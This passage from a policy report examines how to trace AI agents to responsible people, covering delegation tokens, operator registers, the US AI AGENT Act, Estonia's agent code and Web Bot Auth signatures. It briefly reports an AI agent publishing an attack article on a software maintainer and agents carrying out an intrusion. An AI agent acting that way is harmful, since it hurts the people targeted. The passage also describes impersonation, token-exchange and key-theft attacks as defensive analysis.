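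Asking the user to approve every step does not solve the problem. In an example from South's paper, an analyst tells an agent to shift an advertising budget towards the adverts that attract the most clicks, and the agent makes hundreds of changes within seconds. Anyone who had to approve each change would soon stop reading them, so the recorded approvals would be poor evidence of what the person wanted.

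Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which South also describes, deals with this by recording two kinds of approval. The user first signs a statement of what she wants, such as 200 jars for at most $2,000. When the agent finds a suitable offer, she signs again for that basket, or the agent signs for her if the purchase exactly meets her conditions. In a dispute, these signatures would help show whether she had asked for the 3,000 orders.

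Delegation credentials don't help when an agent operates a browser in its owner's logged-in session. The agent never presents a credential, and South considers it nearly impossible to distinguish the agent's actions from the owner's.

Estonia's government announced in June 2026 that it planned to give agents official digital identities. Ilves, who writes in a personal capacity, describes a design under discussion in which a person would receive a second identity code for machines to use. The code would probably start with a 9, and a separate register would link it to its owner. Permissions would attach to it much as they do to an accountant's code. Dozens of agents could share one code, so the tax office would know whose software had filed a return but would need other records to identify which agent instance had done so.

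### When one agent hands work to another

Ideally, the purchasing agent in the example would have given the second agent only part of its authority, such as permission to order 200 jars before noon. The supplier could then check every step back to the shop owner. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed standard, would require this check and forbid any agent to pass on more authority than it has. It also recommends time limits and lets organisations restrict the length of the chain of delegation.

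An agent can narrow the authority it delegates in two ways. It can ask a central server for a new, weaker token each time, which is slower but makes permissions easier to cancel. Or it can use a kind of token that any holder can restrict further without contacting anyone. That is faster, but if the shop owner withdraws her permission, there is no clear way to cancel the copies that agents have already passed on. South therefore suggests limiting how often an agent can use a credential. A token limited to ten orders would have stopped the second agent after the tenth, without any action from the shop owner.

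The chain can break at several points. The second agent may log in to the web shop under its own provider's account, so that the supplier's records end with a company the shop owner has never heard of. Or the first agent may create a helper without anyone noticing. Chan and colleagues observed in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) that no methods existed for telling when an agent had created another.

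The records can also be wrong. *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026) describes a weakness in OAuth's procedure for exchanging tokens, which became known in February 2026. A compromised intermediary can submit a token for a user and a token for an agent from two unrelated delegations, and receive a properly signed token for a delegation that never happened. A supplier who relied on that token might blame a shop owner who had never used the agent. Sweeney proposes that a central server sign a receipt for every handover, so that anyone can check the sequence.

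Records of which agent created which would make investigations easier. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues describe a user whose agent creates several others, possibly at different companies, to make scam phone calls. If each caller's ID refers to the agent that created it, the police can work back from the telephone company's records to the original agent and its user. However, Chan and colleagues concede that the police might be able to trace the user through internet addresses anyway, so the IDs might only save time. A scammer could also choose companies that don't issue IDs.

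### The state of the standards

Existing technology is largely sufficient inside a single company. South finds that OAuth works well when one agent uses several internal tools, employees supervise it as it works and the company's own identity system covers everything. Difficulties arise when an agent works for hours without its user or deals with another organisation. *AI Identity*, a review from April 2026, found no production-ready standard that lets every service along a chain of agents trace the authority back to the person who first granted it.

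Engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, are working on ways to link agents to accountable people. In June 2026, its OAuth group formally took up the topic of agents that act for users. By July, Sweeney had counted several dozen individual drafts on agent identity or delegation.

Most of these are proposals that anyone can submit and that lapse after six months unless renewed. A draft for naming both the user and the agent at the moment of consent expired in February. The IETF has approved a method for carrying a user's identity from one organisation to another, but Sweeney notes that it does not restrict what each party along the way may do.

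Practice is not far ahead of the standards. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and concluded that few documented systems reliably let people trace an agent's actions to a person, limit those actions to what that person delegated, and contest them afterwards. For now, a company that needs traceable agents would do well to keep delegation chains short, avoid handovers to outside agents where it can, and record each handover itself.

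### How well the person's identity is checked

A delegation credential may lead to a name, but the name is only as reliable as the check used to verify it. The table compares common checks.

| Check | What it shows | Main cost | How a fraudster gets round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | Somebody controls the mailbox | Almost none | Opening more mailboxes |
| Phone number | Somebody can receive messages at the number | A phone line | Getting more numbers |
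| Payment card | Somebody has a working card | Excludes people without a card | Using virtual cards |
| Photo of an identity document, often with a selfie | The document looks genuine and the face seems to match | Time, fees and storage of sensitive data | Submitting AI-generated images |
| Government electronic identity | Somebody used keys and codes that the state issued to a known person | A national system, and exclusion of people without papers | Borrowing or stealing the keys and codes |

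Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) discuss most of these weaknesses in *Personhood credentials*. They expect AI to make the fourth check in particular less reliable, and want standards bodies to reconsider how much confidence to place in a selfie. The cheaper checks already allow an underground trade in fake accounts, worth between $4.8 million and $128 million a year as of 2022, by one estimate.

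A government credential is much harder to fake because people usually have to appear in person or show a physical document to get one. Once a country has such a system, using it is easy. Ilves reports that Estonians, who number fewer than 1.5 million, log in with their credentials nearly 500 million times a year. But about 850 million people worldwide have no official identity document, and some 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. A web shop that required a government digital identity would exclude many honest customers, especially abroad.

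An imperfect check can still deter fraud. In the earlier example with better tracing to accounts, the chance of a sanction was 36% times the chance of tracing the account to a person. The fraudster expected to gain $10,000 and risked losing $100,000, so the fraud stops paying once the chance of tracing the account to a person exceeds about 28%. The check has to reach that rate among fraudsters, rather than among customers on average, and an email check is very unlikely to do so.

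### Who gets to see the name

The simplest arrangement is to put the operator's name in an ID that every website can read. The glass supplier would immediately know whom to bill, but every shop, forum and advertiser the agent visited would also learn the operator's name. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues warn that companies could use even a nameless identifier to follow an agent from site to site, much as they follow people with cookies. If the agent ran for a long time, they could learn a lot about its user's preferences and might try to influence what it buys or recommends.

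A trusted intermediary could hold the name instead. The supplier would see only "customer reference 207" and would ask the intermediary for the name if the bill went unpaid. Internet providers already do something similar when they identify a subscriber for a criminal investigation. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues) leaves open who should be able to request a name and on what conditions. If only the police can, the supplier may never recover a few hundred dollars, but if any company can, the arrangement offers little privacy. The intermediary's database would also attract thieves, as the identity data on South Korean websites did, and governments could force the intermediary to hand it over.

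The supplier often doesn't need the operator's name. It may be enough to know that the operator is a registered business or has permission to spend $2,000. The operator can disclose such a fact and keep the rest private by using a *verifiable credential*, a signed statement that its holder can store and present. South and colleagues note another advantage over ordinary logins, which generally depend on a central identity provider that may be able to record where its users go.

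The personhood credentials that Adler and colleagues propose reveal the least about the person. An issuer, such as a tax authority, gives each person at most one. The holder can prove to a website that a real person is behind an agent using a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The holder has a different pseudonym on each site, and the sites and the issuer could not use the credential to link the pseudonyms even if they pooled their records.

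With such credentials, the supplier could limit each person to three customer accounts. The second agent could then no longer invent thousands of buyers, and the supplier could permanently exclude the person behind it instead of blocking one account after another. People could still get around the limit by borrowing or buying credentials, and some might get one from each of several issuers. More importantly, the supplier could not recover its losses. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a victim can sue only an identifiable person, and a personhood credential alone doesn't identify anyone.

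### The case for anonymity

People have good reasons to act anonymously online. Critics of an oppressive government may face punishment for what they write, and employees who expose wrongdoing may lose their jobs. The US Supreme Court has called anonymous speech "an honorable tradition of advocacy and of dissent". These people may also want an agent's help with research or publishing. If every agent had to be traceable to a named person, they would have to work without an agent or trust that nobody would misuse the link.

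The usual reply, as in the business-registration proposal, is to limit identification to high-stakes dealings. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments with IDs. They think the case for requiring IDs is strongest when agents make large financial transactions or contact people, for instance by telephone. In other cases, agents without an ID should still be able to use a service, although the service might limit how many requests they can make.

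This reply is sensible, but such limits may be hard to maintain. Adler and colleagues point to a finding from economics that when people can prove something good about themselves, those who stay silent come under suspicion. If most honest operators identified their agents voluntarily, websites might start to suspect all other agents, and an optional ID would become compulsory in practice.

It is also hard to say which dealings are high-stakes. The agent that attacked the software maintainer Scott Shambaugh did so by publishing an article, which involved no payment and is the kind of act that anonymity is supposed to protect. A threshold for large transactions would have missed the glass supplier's problem if each of the 3,000 orders was small. The supplier would have needed to count orders per person to notice that they belonged together. A personhood credential would allow that without a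 name, and the supplier could then ask for an identity held by an intermediary once the total passed a certain sum.

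## Registering and licensing agents

An intermediary that keeps operators' names could be a company, an industry body or a government office. In July 2026, US Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill that would require companies offering consumer agents to register with a federal agency. In November, Estonia's cabinet approved a bill that would let people officially register an agent acting for them. Neither bill has become law.

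### Being listed, being tested and needing permission

*Registration* puts an agent, a company or a person on a list. *Certification* means an independent body has tested an agent against a published standard. *Licensing* means nobody may operate without permission from an authority, which can refuse or withdraw that permission. Driving involves all three, since a car has a number plate and, in many countries, a regular roadworthiness test, and its driver needs a licence.

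Registration is more useful than certification for tracing an agent to the person responsible for it. If the shop owner's agent had been on a register of operators, the glass supplier would have known whom to bill. A certificate showing that the agent had a working spending cap might have prevented the 3,000 orders, but the supplier could not have used it to find out who owed the money.

Licensing can add to deterrence by giving operators something to lose. In the earlier calculation, a 72% chance of losing a $2,000 account did not stop the fraudster. If he stood to lose a licence worth $20,000 instead, his expected loss would be $14,400, which is more than the $10,000 he hoped to gain. No court would have to act. But this works only if he can't get another licence under a different name.

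A register is in effect a licensing scheme if agents cannot operate without an entry and the registrar can remove entries. A scheme's name may not make this clear, so anyone judging a proposal should check what happens to unregistered agents.

### Whom to list and who may look

A register can list several things, and each choice gives the supplier a different answer.

| What the register lists | What the supplier learns | Number of entries | Main weakness |
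|---|---|---|---|
| Agent instances | Which run of the agent placed the order | One for every task | Most entries are out of date within minutes or hours |
| Agent products | Which software it was and which tests it passed | One per product | The shop owner and the hotel look the same |
| Agent providers | Which company has the customer records | One per company | Everything depends on the provider's own records |
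| Operators | Whom to bill | One per person or company | The register becomes a list of who uses agents |

Registering every instance is impractical. If a product had a million customers who each started 20 instances a day, a register of instances would grow by 20 million entries daily, while a register of operators would need a million entries in total. The extra entries may also add little. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a follow-up investigation by the evaluation group METR found that about 700 agents had carried out the Hugging Face intrusion. If all 700 had been on a register, Hugging Face would have needed to learn only that they belonged to OpenAI.

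It is better to register operators or providers and let the providers number the instances. Telephone regulators similarly give blocks of numbers to phone companies, which keep the subscriber records. Under this arrangement, an investigator needs the provider's record as well as the register entry, so providers must be required to keep those records.

The designer also has to decide how much pressure to put on people to register. If registration is voluntary, honest operators may sign up to gain customers' trust, but fraudsters will not. If websites require it for access, fraudsters have to register or go elsewhere. A law could also ban unregistered agents, but it would be hard to enforce because an agent in a browser can look like a person, and the authorities would mostly discover unregistered agents after something had gone wrong. Even so, failure to register might be easier to prove in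 court than fraud.

A government that ran the register could check applicants against its identity records and compel them to answer, but it could also misuse the register. A large platform might favour its own agents. An independent body would avoid some of these problems, but it would need legal backing to release names and to make operators keep their entries current.

### One entry from issue to removal

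Suppose a country sets up a register of operators, and the owner of the kitchenware shop applies on March 3. She logs in with her government electronic ID, names Purchaser Ltd as her agent provider and gives an emergency contact. The registrar checks these details and issues a code. Purchaser Ltd then attaches the code to the credentials her agents present to web shops, which can check the credentials' signatures.

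When an agent reaches the checkout, the supplier looks up the code. The public part of the entry shows that the code is active, which provider the operator uses and whom to contact in an emergency. The shop owner's name is in a closed part. If she doesn't pay, the supplier sends the registrar the invoice and the signed order, and the registrar gives the supplier her name and notifies her. It also records the request, so that an auditor can later spot a company that looks up customers without good reason.

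If a shop owner sells her shop and its agent on June 1, the registrar must keep her name on record, with an end date for her and a start date for the buyer. An order from May 28 can then still be traced to her, even if the supplier complains in July. The buyer also needs new cryptographic keys, since otherwise the seller could go on ordering in the buyer's name. If nobody reports the sale, the register will be wrong. The law could give the seller a reason to report it by presuming that she is responsible for the agent until she does.

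Suppose the agent starts placing 500 unwanted orders an hour and the registrar suspends its code. A web shop that checks the register at every order stops accepting the agent's orders immediately. A shop that downloads a list of suspended codes once an hour could accept up to 500 more, and one that downloads it once a day could accept up to 12,000. The agent keeps running and can use any site that never checks, so the registrar has to alert Purchaser Ltd as well. The registrar should also offer a fast appeal, because a competitor could file a false complaint to stop the agent's purchases just before Christmas.

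If the operator stops using agents, the registrar closes the entry but keeps it until the time limit for legal claims has passed. Otherwise a fraudster could have his entry erased the day after a crime. The registrar should never give the code to anybody else, because old orders would then be traced to the wrong person.

### The US AI AGENT Act

Warner's bill, S. 5051, is mainly meant to increase competition. It would give consumers the right to have an agent of their choice shop, post or manage accounts for them on large platforms, and would bar the platforms from favouring their own agents. In return, agent providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, which could remove those that broke the rules.

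The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft published on June 29, would require platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year to maintain an interface for agents. A provider would have to register before its agents use such an interface. The FTC could let providers register by *self-attestation*, which means declaring for themselves that they meet the terms. The FTC or a certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration.

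The draft does not specify whether agents may use the platforms during those 180 days. Allowing it could give a dishonest provider about six months of access based only on its own statements, while forbidding it could make a start-up wait just as long for its first customer. In *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), the senator's office describes the list as a registry for "trusted AI agents", but an entry based on self-attestation would give little reason to trust an agent or its provider.

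Certification would be optional. The FTC could recognise independent bodies that publish standards and periodically test whether agents meet them. A certified provider would be presumed to comply with the law, though others could rebut this with evidence. No certification body could belong to a single provider or platform, or get most of its revenue from one. That rule excludes the most obvious conflicts of interest, but a body paid by twenty providers would still have a reason not to fail them. Certificates can also be unreliable, as when TRUSTe issued privacy certificates to websites, often without checking the sites.

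Registered agents would have to follow their users' instructions, protect their data and keep real-time records of what they do. They could not pass authority to another company's agent without the user's express permission. The purchasing agent in the running example would have needed the shop owner's consent before handing the orders to the second agent.

The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) says that only registered agents would get access, so that malicious apps could not pose as helpful ones. It mentions "This Is Your Digital Life", the app linked to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The bill lists providers because the danger in that case came from the company behind the software.

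A list of providers is less useful to a victim who wants to know who set an agent to work. A platform that looked up the shop owner's agent would find Purchaser Ltd. To connect the agent to her, the platform would need a separate check that the request came from a real user, and the FTC would have to write rules for that check. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that people could use the list to establish human ownership of agents, but the draft allows this only indirectly. Another law firm, DLA Piper (2026), expects the registry also to "track designations". If that means recording which user has chosen which agent, the FTC would hold information on the agents of millions of consumers. The June draft does not require such a list.

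The records might not help the victim either. An agent's user could ask to see them, but the draft gives no such right to anyone the agent has harmed. It also exempts records that the user has told the agent to delete, so a dishonest operator could erase them. Only users, large platforms and agents could file complaints under the draft, so a supplier could complain only if it counted as a user. The draft does set up a working group of federal agencies to propose ways to prevent fraud, misuse or mistakes from harming businesses.

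The FTC's main sanction, removal from the register, is also rather blunt. Removing Purchaser Ltd would shut out the hotel and every other honest customer along with the shop owner, so the FTC might hesitate to use it against a big provider. Platforms could act more precisely by refusing an agent that repeatedly facilitates fraud. But if they refused one because of their own security standards, they would have to explain the decision, report it to the FTC and give the provider time to fix the problem, and the provider could appeal. These rules protect small providers from platforms that want to exclude competitors, but they make it riskier for a platform to turn away an agent that merely looks suspicious.

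Davis Wright Tremaine also point out that the bill is written for agents that come in through the special interface, and doesn't deal with agents that control a user's browser and appear to be the user. An operator who wanted to avoid the register could use such an agent, at least until the platform noticed. The bill also leaves open who bears the loss when a properly authenticated agent does something its user never authorised.

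Warner cited the Hugging Face intrusion when he presented the bill. The incident shows the need for good records, but the FTC register would probably not have identified the attackers, because it would cover agents that consumers send to large platforms, not models that a developer is still testing.

### Missing technology and a less independent FTC

In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Goodman (2026), a law professor at Rutgers University, supports the aim of giving users independent agents but argues that the technology to govern agents as the June draft requires does not yet exist. She notes that the draft depends on reliable records of what an agent did and why, but an agent's own account of its reasoning is not reliable enough. When several agents interact, it may also be impossible to trace a bad result to the agent responsible.

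This objection is strongest against the bill's duty of loyalty, because investigators may need to know why an agent chose one offer over another to show that it secretly favoured a platform over its user. The bill's tracing requirements look more achievable, since tracing an order only requires knowing which agent placed it and for whom, and software can record that without insight into the agent's reasoning. Tracing an order through a chain of agents remains difficult, however.

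NIST would be responsible for part of the missing technology. Within 180 days of enactment, it would have to identify or develop standards for delegation credentials that users can cancel, checks of an agent's identity and registration, and auditable records. The IETF's many unfinished drafts show that engineers have not yet agreed on how to do much of this. Goodman thinks the law could work even if it comes before the technology, because a law can push technology forward if a capable institution backs it.

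Goodman is less confident about the FTC. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's authority to dismiss the commissioners of independent agencies. She thinks the registration requirement in particular may depend on the FTC being more independent than it now is. Under political pressure, the FTC might, for example, threaten to deregister a provider that had displeased the president.

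According to the US Senate's record of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), Warner introduced the bill on July 21 with no co-sponsors listed, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. It was pending there when Davis Wright Tremaine described it. Unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

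### Estonia's agent code

Estonia's plan comes closer to registering operators. In the Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (June 17, 2026), Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed a system in which agents could act for people, companies and organisations. An owner could limit an agent to viewing data, preparing a document or making payments up to a certain amount. Michal wanted it to be clear who was acting for whom, with what rights, and who was ultimately responsible.

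The bill that followed is much narrower. According to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), which summarises a report by the public broadcaster ERR, the first version would have let both people and companies register several agents. The revised version lets only individuals register, with one agent each. A shared register links the code to the person, so the authorities can check whom the agent is acting for. The government wants to see how this works before deciding on further steps.

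If each person can register only one agent, a code identifies both the person and the agent. That avoids a weakness of the design Ilves described, in which dozens of agents could share a code. But the rule leaves out companies, which probably have the most use for agents that file reports and pay bills. The shop owner could register one agent in her own name, but not a second one for her customers' emails.

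Delovye Vedomosti (2026), a Russian-language business newspaper in Estonia, reported that the government allowed 12 days for consultation on the draft and that practitioners, public agencies and lawyers all criticised it. Daily Baltic reported that no ministry had approved the draft by the deadline and that the State Chancellery was the only government body that had.

The most detailed objections that Daily Baltic reports came from Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government. In 11 pages of comments, it called the draft incomplete, contradictory and potentially dangerous, and advised ministries not to approve it as written. Arne Ansper, a development manager at the company, argued that registration does not make an agent secure, and that an agent would also need a way to prove its identity and sign documents about as securely as with an Estonian ID card. If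 people gave broad powers to an agent with weaker protection, thieves could attack the agent instead of the card, making the whole system less secure.

Economy minister Liina Vahtras replied that the codes would only help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name, not give agents identities of their own. This is a more modest aim than the "digital identities for AI agents" announced in June, and a code could achieve it for agents that use one honestly. But the reply doesn't resolve Ansper's objection. If a thief takes over an agent, its code will still point to the owner, who may then have to prove that she did not authorise the agent's actions.

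Estonia's cabinet approved a bill on November 12 to let people register a unique agent code. *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that it would do this by amending the Public Information Act. Delovye Vedomosti wrote that supporters called the plan a bold step and critics called it a PR stunt. Parliament still has to pass the bill before it becomes law.

Meanwhile, the state is testing some of what the critics say is missing. The Estonian Information System Authority's €1 million project, *Reason Reserve / Aruait*, will test permission checks and evidence of agents' actions in one complete public service, and examine where a person still has to approve or sign something. The project runs until April 2028, so if parliament acts quickly, people may be able to register agents well before the tests end.

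### Registers of developers and AI systems

Other AI registers would not help the glass supplier find the shop owner. The trade publication The Paypers reported in November 2026 that New York had opened registration for large developers of advanced AI under its RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. The state will know which companies build advanced models but not who uses them. Senator Mark Warner's separate Secure AI Development Act would create a public registry of advanced models, according to his office's *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026). It would also require government-led testing of these models before release, which is closer to certification than registration.

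The EU's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications. An entry describes a system and the company that supplies it. Thousands of employers may use the same system, so the entry does not show who was using it on a given day.

Since 2022, China has required companies whose recommendation algorithms can influence public opinion to file details with the internet regulator and display a filing number. The filing gives the authorities a company to contact, but it does not identify the user behind a particular act. Singapore's governance framework for AI agents, published in January 2026, is voluntary and does not create a register.

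These registers are still useful in an investigation. If a fault in a model makes agents order too much, a regulator needs to reach the developer, who can repair it for everyone. A register of operators serves a different purpose, so a government that has one kind of register may still need the other.

### Number plates and drones

Number plates are a familiar example of tracing through a register. In Britain, the register records a vehicle's *keeper*, who need not be its owner or the person who was driving. The law therefore requires the keeper, when the police ask, to say who was driving at the time of an alleged offence. A similar rule could apply to a register of agents. A company listed as an operator would then have to name the employee who had set a task, and would need internal records to do so.

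Compliance with vehicle rules can be very high. In roadside surveys by Britain's Department for Transport between 2017 and 2023, fewer than 2% of vehicles in traffic were untaxed. Since the surveys rely on cameras that read number plates, a car with a copied plate may count as compliant. A similar survey of agents would be much harder because, although police can see that a car has no plate, a website's operator may not notice that a visitor is an agent. The number of entries in an agent register would therefore be a poor measure of compliance, because nobody would know how many agents were missing from it.

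Small drones are a closer comparison to AI agents, since they are cheap and their operators may be out of sight. The US aviation regulator began requiring most drone owners to register at the end of 2015. A court struck down the rule for hobbyists in 2017, and Congress restored it later that year. A hobbyist gets one number for all her drones, while a commercial operator must register each drone separately. Rules for registering agents could similarly require more detail from companies that run agents for customers.

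People on the ground can't easily read a number on a drone's casing, so most drones that need registration must also broadcast an identifier, their position, and the position of the operator or take-off point. People nearby can receive the signal, but only the authorities can match the identifier to a name. This resembles the arrangement in which a supplier sees an agent's code while an intermediary keeps the name.

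Enforcement began in March 2024. A few months later, the US Government Accountability Office found that police forces it had interviewed knew little about the signals or how to use them in an investigation. The aviation regulator was still working on a way to give them quick access to registration data. An agent register could fail for the same reasons. If a web shop's staff don't know what an agent's code means, or the registrar takes three weeks to answer, a correct entry won't help the shop stop the agent's next order.

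### Costs, small developers and state control

A register is worth having if it prevents more harm than it costs to run. Suppose it has a million operators and costs $5 million a year, or $5 for each operator. If a typical incident causes $2,000 of damage, the register must prevent 2,500 incidents a year to break even, or one for every 400 operators. That seems plausible for agents that spend money or contact strangers, but much less so for agents that summarise documents. A government could replace these invented figures with its own.

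Registration would help mostly with careless operators, who have no reason to hide. A determined fraudster may stay off the register, use a stolen identity or pay a stranger to register for him. If access required registration, getting around it would still take time and money, which might be enough to stop frauds that bring in only a few hundred dollars.

Certification costs the most per user for small developers. If an assessment costs $50,000, a provider with a million customers pays 5 cents per customer, while a student whose agent has 100 users pays $500 per user. The June draft of the US bill counts a person who runs an agent only for herself as a provider, so she would have to register with the FTC before using it on a large platform. Self-attestation would be cheaper but less informative.

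Exempting all small providers would give fraudsters an obvious way around the register. Basing exemptions on what an agent can do would be safer. A platform could, for example, let each person's unregistered agents spend up to $50 a day in total and enforce the limit itself.

A government register also creates risks for people who have done nothing wrong. If every website asks the registrar whether a code is active, the registrar learns which sites each operator's agents visit. Websites can avoid this by downloading a complete list of suspended codes, but then they learn of suspensions later. A daily list may be better for a forum, since learning of a suspension late does limited damage and a record of visits could reveal someone's politics. A bank has stronger reasons to check the code for every transaction.

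Suspending a code could also become a way to punish critics, especially if people come to depend on agents for banking and public services. Each suspension should therefore require a stated reason and be open to a quick appeal in court. Keeping the registrar separate from the police would also help, because investigators would then have to justify each request for a name.

Estonia is starting with one agent per person, which keeps these risks small and lets the government learn from the results before it expands the scheme. The government could judge the scheme's success by how often people with a complaint about an agent reach the person responsible, and how long that takes. The number of codes issued would be a poor measure, since people might register out of curiosity and never use their codes.

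## Checking that an agent's identity is genuine

A registration code or a delegation credential helps the glass supplier only if the agent presenting it is the one it belongs to. If a fraudster can impersonate the shop owner's agent, even a perfect register will lead the supplier to the shop owner instead of the fraudster.

### Names that anyone can copy

A program that requests a page from a website normally sends a *user agent string*, a line of text that names the program. For example, ChatGPT sends "ChatGPT-User" when it opens a page for a user, and Anthropic's crawler, which collects pages in bulk, sends "ClaudeBot". Anyone can write a program that sends the same string.

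GreyNoise, a company that sells data on internet attacks, tracked forged crawler names between July 28 and August 23, 2026. Requests using six crawler names that belong to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Perplexity came in similar numbers from the same 824 internet addresses. The software sending them was looking for passwords and cloud access keys, which real crawlers have no reason to request. All four companies publish the addresses their crawlers use, and none of the 824 was on their lists.

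The forged ClaudeBot string matched the real one exactly, but other forgeries were careless. GreyNoise counted 263,849 sessions under the name Google-Extended, which no Google crawler sends. Publishers only put that name in a settings file to opt out of AI training. Search Engine Journal found that some impostors in a new site's logs used Googlebot strings for products Google had retired years ago.

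These counts show that forgery happens on a large scale, but not what share of agent traffic is forged. HUMAN Security, which sells protection against bots, estimated that 5.7% of the requests its customers received under AI crawlers' names were fake. It counted a request as fake if it used a crawler's official name but came from outside the network that the crawler's owner had documented. A competitor, DataDome, recorded 7.9 billion AI agent requests in January and February 2026 and found that impostors most often used the name of Meta's crawler, followed by ChatGPT-User. Both companies benefit when website owners worry about impostors, and their customers may attract more impostors than other sites do.

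A request that fails such a check isn't necessarily a forgery. Watanabe and Nakayashiki (2026), in *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?*, examined four weeks of logs from Glasp, the company they work for. Cloudflare, which handles the site's traffic, verified none of the requests made under the name Perplexity-User. Impostors may have sent them all, or Cloudflare may not treat that agent as a verified bot.

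Checking addresses still stops many impostors. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) visited 10,000 popular sites with software that changed only its declared name. When the software called itself ChatGPT-User, 21% of the sites refused it, compared with 0.5% when it called itself the Firefox browser. The researchers then requested some of the same pages through Anthropic's real fetcher, which uses a published address, and received 77% of the pages that sites had refused to their imitation.

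Honest agents that cannot prove who they are meet the same refusals, and most of these refusals stop when the agent claims to be a browser. Developers of small agents therefore have a reason to hide what their software is. They cannot easily solve the problem by publishing a list of their agents' IP addresses. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, point out that dedicated addresses are expensive and may have a bad reputation from earlier use. Addresses rented from a cloud company do little to identify which of its customers sent a request.

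### How an agent signs a request

A digital signature can identify an agent's provider wherever the agent runs. HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421), a standard the IETF published in February 2024, specifies how to sign chosen parts of a web request. Meunier, an engineer at Cloudflare, and Major, who works at Google, adapt it to agents in a draft for the IETF's Web Bot Auth group. The group adopted the draft on September 1, 2026, and it may still change.

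In the running example, the procedure would look like this:

1. Purchaser Ltd creates a private key and a matching public key. It publishes the public key in a *key directory*, a file at a fixed location on its own website. The entry can include an expiry date, and the sample key in the draft is valid for 30 days.
2. The purchasing agent prepares an order. Its software chooses which parts of the request to sign. These must include the web shop's domain and the location of the key directory. They can also include the page the agent is requesting, the type of request and a hash of the order.
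3. The software adds the current time, an expiry time and a fingerprint of the key. It signs all of this with the private key and sends the signature along with the order.
4. The supplier's server fetches the key directory, or uses a copy it has stored, and finds the key with the right fingerprint. It then checks that the signature fits the request and has not expired.
5. If the check succeeds, the server records the directory's location as the agent's identity and applies the supplier's own rules, such as a limit on orders per hour.

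Simon Willison, a programmer, found such a signature in August 2025 when he looked at a request from ChatGPT's agent. The signature covered the site's domain, the type of request, the page and the directory's location. It was valid for one hour and contained a *nonce*, a random value meant for a single use.

Small programming errors can make a site reject a genuine signature. The ticket marketplace SeatGeek, which wrote its own check for ChatGPT's signatures, warns against including search terms in the page's path or assuming that the signed parts always come in the same order. Most sites would do better to leave the check to the company that carries their traffic.

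Websites also need to distinguish a false signature from one they could not check. If Purchaser Ltd's website is down, the supplier's server may be unable to fetch the key, but that is not evidence for or against the agent's identity. Meunier and Major recommend treating such a request as unverified rather than invalid. Otherwise an outage at one provider would make all its customers look like impostors.

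### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that somebody with a key from that directory signed those parts of the request. According to Meunier and Major, it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. A fraudster can register a new domain, publish a key there and produce valid signatures. If websites block that domain, the fraudster can register another.

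The supplier can tell that an agent comes from the same source as last week's agent, and treat it according to how that source has behaved. This helps honest providers build a reputation that impostors can't use. The check is less useful against somebody who has no reputation to lose.

The shop owner's unpaid orders and the hotel's paid ones would also look alike, because both would carry Purchaser Ltd's signature. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon's agent service, Bedrock AgentCore, also signs its agents' web traffic with its own key, although keys for individual customers are planned. Meunier and Major advise against tying a key to a particular human, because websites could then use it to track that person.

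Cloudflare wants to give websites more than this. It complains in *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) that servers see only the intermediary, not the user behind the agent. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that sites can now use a hashed user ID to act on a single account behind a shared agent. The supplier could use such an ID to block the shop owner's agent while still serving the hotel, but it would still need her name from Purchaser Ltd to send her a bill.

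A signature also does not show what the user has allowed. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a way for websites to state their conditions to agents, notes that Web Bot Auth still lacks a format for delegation credentials and that the group's charter does not cover one. The Web Bot Auth draft lets several parties sign the same request. If an agent uses another company's remote browser, both can sign, and the website can verify that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature. But this does not prove that the agent authorised the browser to act for it.

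Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, propose a system that would let websites admit wanted bots and limit their requests without linking any request to a particular sender. That would suit a news site that only wants to avoid being overloaded, but not the glass supplier, who needs to know where to send a complaint.

### Attacks and defences

Signatures stop an impostor who has only copied a name, but he has other options.

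| Attack | Main defences | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Copying an agent's name | Checking a signature or the sender's address | Many genuine requests are unsigned, so sites cannot simply reject those |
| Replaying a signed message | Short expiry, signing more of the request, nonces | Reuse before expiry if the site does not remember nonces |
| Stealing a key | Short-lived keys, secure chips, removing the key from the directory | Sites may accept the key until they refresh their copy of the directory |
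| Hijacking a genuine agent | Limits on what any agent can do | Harm within those limits, under a genuine identity |
| Deceiving or breaking into an issuer | Lists of trusted issuers, public logs | Harm done before anyone notices |

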